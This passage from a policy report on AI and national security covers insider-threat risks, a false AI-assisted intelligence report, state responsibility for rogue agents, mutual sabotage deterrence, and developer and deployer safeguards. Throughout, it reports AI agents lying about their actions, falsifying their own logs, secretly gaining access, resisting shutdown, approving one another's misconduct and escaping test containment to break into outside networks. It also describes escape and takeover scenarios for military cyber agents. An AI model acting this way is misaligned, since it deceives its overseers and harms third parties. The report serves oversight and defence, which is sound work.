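Models have also lied about their actions, secretly gained extra access and interfered with oversight, which would make any of these harms harder to detect. One human insider, the FBI official Robert Hanssen, spied for Moscow on and off for about two decades before his arrest.

Most of this evidence comes from controlled experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model may not behave the same way in real use. They mention only occasional anomalies outside the laboratory and describe no case of a misaligned model damaging a government from within. They recommend more testing for this kind of behaviour, and three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which does such testing. The risk is a projection, but the incidents of summer 2026, after the paper, make it easier to believe.

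#### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The paper calls the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable". That is true of the damage. A leaked war plan is just as useful to an enemy whether a model or a person leaked it, and a government can reduce the harm in both cases by limiting insiders' access and watching how they use it. The comparison is much less useful for judging how often insiders fail and how to stop them.

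If one in every 1,000 humans or AI models that pass vetting is dangerous, an agency with 1,000 human analysts should expect to have about one dangerous insider. An agency that runs 1,000 copies of a single model will usually have none, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that all its copies share a dangerous flaw. The average is the same, but agencies have survived individual traitors many times and have never had to cope with a whole department of them. A shared flaw would not necessarily appear in every copy at once, since each copy gets different instructions and material. In the British test, for example, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs.

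Shared flaws also weaken one of the oldest defences against insiders, the requirement for a second person's approval. If two independent reviewers would each wrongly approve a dangerous action one time in 100, both will do so one time in 10,000. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and repeats its mistakes half the time, the rate rises to one in 200. Agencies that use AI to check AI should therefore use models from different developers, which may still share some flaws, or have a person do the checking.

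A government also cannot deter a model with the threat of prosecution. Hanssen received a life sentence, partly as a warning to others. A developer can delete or retrain a model, but nobody knows whether that prospect would restrain it. Some experiments have found models resisting shutdown, so the threat might even encourage concealment. Many of the signs investigators look for in people, such as debts, heavy drinking and relatives abroad, don't apply to models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest adapting the government's guidelines for granting security clearances, but only a few, such as those on handling protected information, would transfer easily.

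A government can vet and control an AI model more easily than a human employee in some ways. An agency can put a model through thousands of simulated temptations before giving it any access, which no human applicant would tolerate. It can also record everything the model does and withdraw every copy at once. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, and an agency that depends on one model may hesitate to switch it off during a crisis. The agency would also need to vet each new version of the model as it would a new employee.

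Most existing rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover AI. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap could make AI models riskier than people, though a model with very limited access could still be safer than an official with extensive access.

#### Limiting what the model can do

The surest way to contain an insider is to withhold access the job doesn't need. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) shows how an agency could work out which permissions to remove. The agency would give the model realistic problems, study its wrong answers and identify the access the model would need to act on them.

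In one invented example, an AI assistant handles 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing, and only some lines have a classification mark. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. If the assistant treats the unmarked lines as unclassified, or includes them without checking, it may reveal top secret information. If it quietly marks them all top secret, it may hide material that the analyst is entitled to see. The correct response is to leave those lines out, tell the analyst, and propose markings for a human to confirm.

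The remedy removes two of the ten permissions held by the assistant in the example: writing its own markings onto the notes and drawing summaries from unmarked lines. The assistant can still do its job but can no longer make the dangerous mistakes. This method works whether those mistakes would have come from misalignment, hijacking or plain error. It would also constrain a rival-state model with a backdoor if an agency or contractor carelessly installed one. However, it covers only the mistakes found in testing.

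### Mistaken military and intelligence decisions

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on September 18. Schuler gives the sequence as CNN's four anonymous sources described it:

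1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and, according to two of the sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board.
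5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", though the second remark is one person's opinion. Boarding a ship by mistake would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, but governments have settled serious incidents before. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command had not immediately responded either. All these accounts depend on CNN's sources, so the outline is credible but lacks official confirmation.

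The chatbot answered the question it was asked, and people did everything that followed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI can operate as its developers trained it and still contribute to a disaster if the system around it lacks the right constraints. Here the missing constraint was a check on the chatbot's answer before it went into the official report. The report's familiar format made the mistake worse, because readers had no obvious reason to treat it differently from any other report.

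An uninstructed agent could cause the same kind of crisis by sending out a report without approval, or by inventing a source to finish an assignment. A rival state could cause one by slanting the information, even without building the model. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an investigation of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. It found 37 English-language items from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the archive, but the 250-document backdoor experiment suggests that even a small share could do harm. Testers also got an American model, Llama 3.1, to reproduce a Russian disinformation article about "biolabs" almost word for word.

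#### Who checks the machine's work?

The vessel case ended well because somebody examined the original intelligence, but people often don't check. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites research from the Wharton business school, which found that people using AI models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Requiring a human to approve each decision gives little protection if the human approves almost everything.

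Speed makes it harder to check targets properly. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Military Times, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have shared the work. One strike hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, which did not show that the building had become a school.

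Critics at first blamed AI for a deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans. Both explanations could be true, because software that speeds up targeting leaves people less time to notice an out-of-date record. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Without them, nobody outside the government can tell whether that happened.

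The Pentagon's safeguards are thin given how quickly it is adopting AI. Its January 2026 strategy states that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI output. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by February the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

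Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. In the survey, 96% of respondents said that a human must make any decision to use them, and in July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from deciding on a launch or detonation. Bad information remains a danger because AI is entering the systems that detect attacks and advise commanders. Respondents feared an accident in this area more than a deliberate act.

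### Help towards mass-casualty weapons

AI could also help somebody obtain a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. This remains a projection, since none of the 2026 incidents described above involved such a weapon. But the possible death toll is so high that governments need to prepare before a first case occurs.

As with hacking, the danger from a rival-state model depends more on whether it is open-weight than on where it was built. It would probably help small groups without weapons scientists the most and hostile governments with their own the least.

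A rogue agent is a less likely route, because it would need a reason to seek such a weapon and people or laboratories to do the physical work, perhaps without their knowing its purpose. The physical work also limits what a human user can do with a model's advice. Materials, equipment and practical skill are harder to get than information, and acquiring each one gives the authorities a chance to notice.

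Survey respondents thought AI was lowering the barriers to chemical and biological misuse faster than defences were improving. Only about 15% listed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks among their main fields, so this judgement probably rests on the views of fewer than 20 specialists. Respondents also thought AI could be used to spot dangerous pathogens early, which would help against natural outbreaks as well.

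## Who is responsible when an AI agent attacks, and can it be deterred?

When an attack shuts down a country's hospitals, the government has to choose a response before it knows much about the cause. If a rival state ordered the attack, doing nothing may invite another, but if someone's AI agent attacked without being told to, retaliation could start a conflict over an accident. The traces on the hospitals' servers might look the same in both cases, and a state that ordered the attack has a reason to claim that its agent went rogue.

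In a hypothetical case, a company in country A publishes an open-weight model. A contractor in country B builds an agent on it and runs the agent on rented machines in country C. The agent disables the patient records of 40 hospitals in country D, and some patients die because ambulances have to take them farther. Country D needs to find out which system acted, who operated it, and who is legally responsible for it. These are separate questions, though people often use "attribution" for all three.

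### Finding the system and its operator

D's investigators could probably trace the attack to the machines in C, and they might identify the model if the agent left files behind. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so its origin is poor evidence of who used it. The LAMEHUG malware, which Russian hackers used to spy on Ukraine, relied on a Chinese AI model hosted by an American company.

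To find the operator, D needs C's help to get the cloud company's customer records. These may point to the contractor, or to an innocent customer whose account the contractor had stolen. D then has to work out whether anybody meant to hit the hospitals. Investigators usually infer a human hacker's intent from the targets and the timing. An AI agent often produces better evidence, a written log of its instructions and reasoning, but the suspect holds it. If B handed over a log to prove that the shutdown was an accident, D would have to consider whether B had edited it. The agent might also have altered the log, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own.

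B might also deny responsibility in good faith. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face intrusion. A government that denied an attack for nine days and then admitted that its agent had done it would appear to have lied, even if it had believed its denials.

How sure D needs to be depends on what it plans to do. A reasonable suspicion is enough for a phone call to B. Sanctions require evidence that allies will believe. The International Court of Justice has demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges against a state, but governments have no agreed standard for accusations they make outside court.

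### How the law applies to each country

The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules on state responsibility in articles it completed in 2001. Courts treat most of them as binding customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, such as its army and intelligence services, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for what private people do mainly when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. An AI agent is neither an organ nor a person, so lawyers would most naturally treat it as a tool of whoever ran it.

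The court has set a high bar for control. In 1986 it found that the United States had trained, financed and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not answer for their abuses without "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. B's position therefore depends on its relationship with the contractor:

| What happened in B | Does B answer for the attack? |
|---|---|
| B's intelligence service told the contractor to disable the hospitals | Yes |
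| The service ran the agent itself, to spy on D's health ministry, and the agent went further | Probably, because the service is an organ of the state |
| The service hired the contractor for the same spying, and the agent went further | Disputed; it depends on how closely the service controlled the operation |
| The service hired the contractor to test B's own hospitals, and the agent strayed abroad | Probably not |
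| The contractor acted alone | No, though B may have to stop the contractor once it knows |

The law is disputed when an agent strays from its instructions, and this is the case a state using contractors would most like to exploit. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives private people lawful instructions is not generally responsible if they carry them out unlawfully. But if the state has effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even when they ignore particular instructions. An agent that runs for days without supervision is hardly under anyone's effective control, so a state could weaken the case against itself by supervising less. One answer would be to judge the decision to release an agent that was known to stray, rather than each step the agent took. That seems sensible, but it is an argument about what the law should be, and international courts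 have not yet settled it.

Even if the attack counts as B's, B is responsible only if the attack also broke an obligation that B owed to D, and the claim that it was an accident carries more weight here. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs requires coercion, which an accident does not involve. When the United States claimed self-defence against Iran in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the court considered whether whoever laid a mine had intended to hit American ships. Many governments think that disabling another country's infrastructure violates its sovereignty whatever the intent, but Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule for cyber operations. D might therefore be entitled to compensation without having any right to use force.

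Country A is not responsible on these facts. The company that published the model is not part of the state, and a state that helps another state break the law is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. Letting a company publish a model for the whole world is far from knowingly helping another state break the law. The conclusion would be different if A's government had ordered a backdoor and then used it against the hospitals.

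For country C, the relevant rule is that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

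This is the most useful rule for rogue agents, because D can invoke it without knowing who the operator is or what anyone intended. C did nothing wrong while it was unaware of the agent, but once D has told C which machines are involved, C has to take reasonable steps, such as ordering the cloud company to suspend the account. If C does nothing for a week, it is responsible for that failure, but not for the attack itself. If the agent moved between providers in ten countries, D would have to make ten such requests. Some governments, including the United States, doubt that the duty is binding in cyberspace, and the UN's 2015 version for computer networks is voluntary.

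If B or C has broken an obligation, D may take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful and are meant to make that state comply. If no state is responsible, D could still plead necessity. This can excuse action against a grave and imminent danger when nothing else would work and the action does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. D might use it to justify disabling the machines in C if it could not reach anyone there.

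### Why threats of punishment are not enough

A threat of punishment works only on somebody whom the victim can identify, who expects the punishment to follow, and who values something that the victim can take away. Let *g* be what an attacker expects to gain, *c* the cost of the punishment and *p* the chance of suffering it. A rational attacker holds back if

*p* × *c* > *g*

Nobody knows what today's agents value, if anything, so the threat of punishment has to be aimed at the people and states behind them. Deterring them is harder because they can claim that their agent went rogue. Suppose state B would gain 10 units from using an agent to close state D's hospitals during a dispute, and would lose 40 if D punished it. If D can identify B half the time, the expected punishment is 20, and B holds back. If D also accepts the excuse three times out of four, the expected punishment falls to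 5 and the attack becomes worthwhile. But if D never accepts the excuse, it will sometimes punish B for a genuine accident.

D can reduce this problem by demanding in either case that B stop the agent, hand over the records and pay for the damage. D would keep sanctions and retaliation for cases where the evidence shows intent or B refuses to cooperate. B would then gain less by lying, although a rich state might decide the attack was worth the bill.

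Punishment can deter the carelessness that leads to an accident, though not the accident itself, since nobody chose it. If the contractor's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 million in damage, the expected damage is $500,000. Monitoring that removed 90% of the risk would be worth $450,000 to a contractor who had to pay in full, but only $1,800 to one with just $2 million to lose. Holding operators responsible therefore works well on large companies but badly on small ones, unless the law also requires insurance or makes the client pay.

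Defence, which strategists call deterrence by denial, avoids most of these difficulties. If D's hospitals can isolate an intruder and carry on with paper records, a spy agency gains less from attacking them and a stray agent does less damage. D doesn't have to identify the attacker first. But D must protect every hospital all the time, and no defence stops everything.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

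A more drastic idea is to stop a rival from building the most dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals already deter each other from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It reasons that no state can let a rival build such a system alone, because the rival would either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Each state will therefore sabotage a rival's project that gets too close, and because each expects this, none should try.

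"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible actions escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider war, though physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, according to the paper. Defending a project would be hard because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

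Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this balance to last on its own. Each side would have to know which actions the other would treat as more serious, and know that the other was ready to carry out its threats. States would have to keep large stocks of AI chips away from reckless governments and groups, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacked an ordinary consumer service by mistake.

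Critics doubt that these conditions can hold, mainly because of timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, so a state can wait for one before retaliating. MAIM requires a state to attack before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of how close the rival is to building something that has never existed. The leading labs reportedly hold models far stronger than their public ones, so a foreign government cannot judge their progress from their public products.

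The proposal favours covert sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, so a sabotaged run may look like an ordinary failure. But a state that thinks its run simply failed will start again, while one that suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country. Nuclear powers would then face the problem D had with the hospitals. Sabotage may also delay a state only briefly if copies of the weights survive elsewhere. Tampering with a very capable model could even make it harder to control, which is one of the outcomes MAIM is supposed to prevent.

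Supporters can reply that a delay is useful and that even an unreliable threat gives states a reason to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will push states towards verification. They make a convincing case that a race for dominance would provoke sabotage, but a much weaker one that the result would be a stable peace. The standoff would also not help D, because A's model is already public and the contractor needs only rented machines. For that kind of danger, they rely on a separate policy of keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

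### Could a state's own cyber agents escape?

States have better reasons than companies to build agents that are hard to stop. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, define MAICAs as fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations. They argue that researchers had overlooked the danger, with AI safety specialists worried about a future superintelligence and military ethicists about "killer robots". Unlike a robot, which soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, a software agent that escapes control can copy itself.

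They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services puts pressure on an enemy. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. When they wrote, in June 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a MAICA. The main gap was the lack of a system that could reliably direct a whole operation. The incidents of 2026 have narrowed that gap considerably, though none of them involved a military agent that escaped from its owner.

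Dubber and Lazar answer three objections, with mixed success:

- **Autonomous agents are too fragile.** They point out that the WannaCry and NotPetya programs of 2017 caused more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt at all. This is a good answer as far as damage goes, but it doesn't show that an agent could survive for long.
- **Defenders would notice such large models.** They cite thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without timely detection. But the copied model would still need powerful chips to run on. They suggest spreading the model over many machines, and accept that this would slow it down.
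- **States could ban them.** Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't reveal the software flaws it exploits without making them useless. That is a strong reason to doubt that a ban would work. Their further worry, that a ban would make defenders complacent, is less convincing, since armies still train against chemical weapons.

Their strongest argument is that a state would want a military agent that can survive while a capable enemy tries to find and remove it. The same qualities would help the agent survive its own operators' attempts to remove it. But military commanders also want weapons that obey them, so they have good reason to build in limits. It is uncertain whether those limits would hold, because agents tested in 2026 readily worked around theirs.

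Dubber and Lazar also warn governments not to give these agents to proxies for deniability. In the case of B, an intelligence service that keeps its distance from a contractor so that nobody can prove it was in control will also find it harder to intervene when the agent reaches the hospitals.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that governments and armed groups short of time and staff in small wars may deploy AI hastily and give it jobs that people used to do. In a confused war with many AI systems, people would also find it harder to notice, trace and stop a loss of control. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of the dangers they examine and don't try to quantify it. The danger depends on such groups getting very capable AI, which open-weight models make more likely.

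### Private companies in US cyber operations

In August 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered a programme in which authorised companies would spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt them online, under federal control and oversight. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that the memorandum doesn't rule out AI agents. The article infers that the government is probably open to using them, partly because the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies in the AI industry in May. It doesn't report that any company has used AI agents under the programme yet.

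The memorandum covers any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against American interests, unless the group formally belongs to another country's government or takes all its orders from one. If the intelligence agencies can't show that a group is connected to a government, companies may treat it as a permitted target.

This presumption is risky because the connection is often unclear. A lack of proof usually protects a foreign government from blame under the law of state responsibility, but under the memorandum it permits an attack. A criminal group that works part-time for an intelligence service could easily qualify as a target, and the service might regard an operation against the group as an attack on itself. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force, but an agent that strays may cause harm that nobody considered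 likely.

If an American company's agent reached D's hospitals, the United States would struggle to call the incident a private matter, because federal control and oversight are close to what the rule on direction or control requires. That could be an advantage, since a government that expects to answer for its contractors has more reason to supervise them.

Just Security proposes eight safeguards for any use of AI in the programme. Before deployment, officials would test the systems in realistic simulated networks and certify them, with notice to Congress. During operations, companies would need live monitoring, a way to intervene or shut the agent down, and logs that nobody can alter. The list also includes a narrower set of targets, heavier penalties for companies and stricter reporting when an agent exceeds its limits. The logs would be particularly useful in a crisis because they could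 help the United States show a foreign government that an attack was an accident, though that government would need a reason to trust the logs.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to prepare for that conversation. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls, which probably made agreement easier. News accounts have since mixed written commitments with officials' descriptions of private conversations, but only the written commitments can be checked word for word.

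| Date in 2026 | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|
| September 25–26 | Written statements from both governments | An AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents |
| September 26 | Chinese written statement | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication |
| November 10 | Bessent's prepared remarks | The channel is for alerting each other to serious incidents |
| November 19 | Chinese written account of a meeting | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |
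| November 20 | Bessent's spoken account on television | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The September texts are the firmest. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describe the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, except that the American text uses "SI" for AI. Both say only that the countries agreed to establish a channel, so it may not be working yet. Neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or specifies who would answer a call.

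Bessent gave some of these details in November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These were one government's expectations, stated before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

The two accounts of human control also differ. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and doesn't mention military decisions. The account of a military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By November 28, neither government had explained how the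 agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Requiring people to be "involved" would be a weak safeguard even if the requirement were put in writing. People were involved at every stage when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false AI-assisted report. People also approved the main steps of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, and sometimes took only a few minutes to do so. A narrower promise can be more useful because it identifies the decision that people must control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

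The incident channel has more practical value, but a 1971 agreement suggests that it lacks a promise to help stop the agent. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the weapon's owner promised to try to make it harmless. If the agent in the invented case belonged to one of today's two powers and the hospitals to the other, it would not be enough for the owner to call and say "that was our agent", since a deliberate attacker could say the same. The owner would also have to help shut the agent down and hand over its logs, which might expose a secret intelligence tool. Neither government has publicly promised to do that.

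## How AI developers and network owners can defend themselves

OpenAI could have stopped all its agents by ending the test while they were inside Hugging Face, but it didn't know about the break-in. Hugging Face found the intruders but could only shut them out of its own systems.

A defender's options depend on its position. A developer trains and tests the model, so it can retrain, confine or switch off the model. A deployer runs an agent, usually one built on somebody else's model. It can rarely fix the model, but it decides what the agent is allowed to access. A target owns the network under attack and often can't tell whose agent is attacking. One company can hold more than one of these positions, as OpenAI did when its agents took over one of its own research clusters.

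### Ten practices for developers

The most detailed official advice for developers is the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of it is ordinary network security. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented the summer's testing failures. Thallam attributes those failures to faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting the people testing them.

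The first practice is to **prepare** by putting technical controls in place. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, run it on machines that they discard after one use, and limit communication between agents to intended channels. The last two measures address the message board that OpenAI's agents built on a shared service. Developers should also state the task's scope and restrictions clearly. Anthropic had not specified in its prompts which systems its agents could attack, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone.

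The agencies recommend restricting network access with a strict allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it, and routing any traffic that has to leave through a monitored gateway. Anthropic's partner left a connection open by mistake. With an allowlist, a similar mistake would probably not have let the agents reach most of the internet. The agencies also ask developers to watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. An agent would need such a channel to keep running outside its developer's control.

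The second practice is to prepare staff for incidents. Developers should set criteria for judging how serious an incident is, run drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders and work with independent auditors. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test whose agents were using the message board. Written criteria might have changed their advice.

**Detection.** Developers should monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover the tests that went wrong, and nobody was watching the British test live. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. AI labs moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer, but Verma thinks detection still lags.

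Human reviewers can't read every transcript. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is so much data. Spending one minute on each of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would take one person about 4,500 working years. Johnson reads the October guidance as a caution against relying on AI alone for monitoring. People could sensibly read whatever the AI monitor flags as serious, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what it misses.

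When responding to undesired activity, developers should shut it down and collect, keep and analyse the evidence. These tasks can conflict, because the quickest repair may destroy the evidence. OpenAI, for example, wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt its package service. Some of its agents also falsified their own logs, which is a good reason to store logs where agents can't change them.

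Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to adopt shutdown policies and want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executive involvement makes more sense for restarting than for pausing. An engineer who sees an agent attacking a third party should be able to stop the test without anyone else's approval, since an unnecessary pause usually wastes only some computing time.

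**Recover.** The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. Of the ten practices, this one would most clearly have changed the outcome at OpenAI, because the attack on Hugging Face began only after the company restarted its tests.

**Report.** The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents had broken into might never have found out about it if Anthropic had not called them.

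### What is voluntary and what is unfinished

All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies aimed them mainly at developers and testers, and said only that they "may also apply" to deployers. A few days later, in a press release, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. That advice seems too broad, because a dentist whose agent books appointments needs to limit the agent's access but doesn't need a plan to stop it copying model weights.

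The agencies left two areas for future work: a common severity score, and how to use AI to "red-team" critical systems (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses). For now, they advise red-teaming with AI only where an agent that strays from its task could not harm a critical system. That is prudent after the summer's incidents, but it means power and water companies can't safely use one of the fastest ways to find their own faults.

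Responsibilities are also unsettled. In November, NIST reported on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's plans include updating its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users each have to do. Until it does, a hospital whose agent misbehaves may not know whether to call the model's developer, the company that built the agent or its own security contractor first.

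The British government is taking a similarly voluntary approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI proposes working with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements. AISI warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and OpenAI's own trouble began in ordinary training.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further in one respect by calling for developers to be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of AI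 capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

A safety case is of little use unless someone has the power to reject it. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's risk report but has no power to stop a training run. According to Johnson, critics also complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms. Investigating the Hugging Face case required both an incident-response firm's skill in tracing an intruder through a network and METR's skill in studying a model's reasoning.

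### Advice for organisations that use agents

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It groups the risks of agentic AI into five categories. The examples below involve a hypothetical company that uses agents to book staff travel.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
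| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | The booking agent can read the whole payroll |
| Design and configuration | A poor set-up leaves gaps from the start | A password from the trial period still works |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | It cancels one employee's seat to make room for another |
| Structure | Connected agents pass a failure along | One agent reports a false fare and another pays it |
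| Accountability | Nobody can establish why something happened | The records don't show which agent approved the payment |

The agencies' general advice is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk before efficiency. Reversibility is especially useful because it doesn't depend on predicting the cause of a failure. If the travel company holds every payment for an hour, an employee can cancel a bad one whether it came from a software error, a hijacking or an agent that exceeded its authority. But nobody can recall a confidential file once an agent has sent it to a stranger, so actions like that need a person's approval beforehand.

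According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the agencies recommend that organisations test agents in a separate environment and widen their access gradually. They also advise organisations to stop agents from changing their own permissions, and to keep a list of approved outside tools, since a malicious tool can carry a false but persuasive description. People, rather than the AI, should decide in advance when an agent has to check in with a human.

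The agencies pay particular attention to systems in which several agents work together. An attacker who compromises an agent with few permissions may be able to influence a more powerful one that relies on its output. The organisation therefore has to consider which agents rely on each other's output, as well as limiting each agent's access. Separate logs make such an attack harder to investigate, so the agencies suggest combining them into one record that a person can read.

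For riskier decisions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before any of them acts. But agreement among copies of one model is poor evidence that an action is safe. In the Hugging Face attack, agents approved one another's misconduct. The agencies also recommend adding human control in higher-risk systems, which is more dependable.

### Precautions with a rival-state model

A buyer considering a model from a rival state should first decide where to run it. Running downloaded weights on its own computers, or with a cloud company in a country it trusts, keeps users' data away from a host in the rival state. The buyer should also ask its software suppliers which models they use and where they run them.

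The next precaution is isolation, which keeps even a hijacked agent from sending files out. If an agent needs some internet access, the allowlist and monitored gateway that the US agencies recommend to developers would work here too. Isolation doesn't protect the buyer from bad output, though, so the buyer should review any code the model writes before using it.

Testing can reveal common faults, such as slanted summaries or a tendency to follow planted instructions. A buyer should use its own tasks and languages, and run the same tests on a model from another country, since many faults are shared by all models. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the buyer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be nearly 1 in 1,000, or about ten failures a day for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day.

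That rule applies only to tasks like the ones in the test, so it provides almost no information about whether a model has a backdoor with a rare trigger. For sensitive work, the buyer should therefore spend more on isolation than on testing. It should also record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested, so it can later confirm that it is running the same copy. Before installing a new version, it should repeat the tests. A careful organisation would take most of these precautions with an American model as well.

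### Defending a network against somebody else's agent

The target of an attack by an AI agent can't retrain the agent's model or limit its permissions. In a May report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) divide the defences against attacking agents into four layers. The last column of the table adds who is best placed to act.

| Layer | Aim | Mainly a job for |
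|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of dangerous hacking ability | AI developers and governments |
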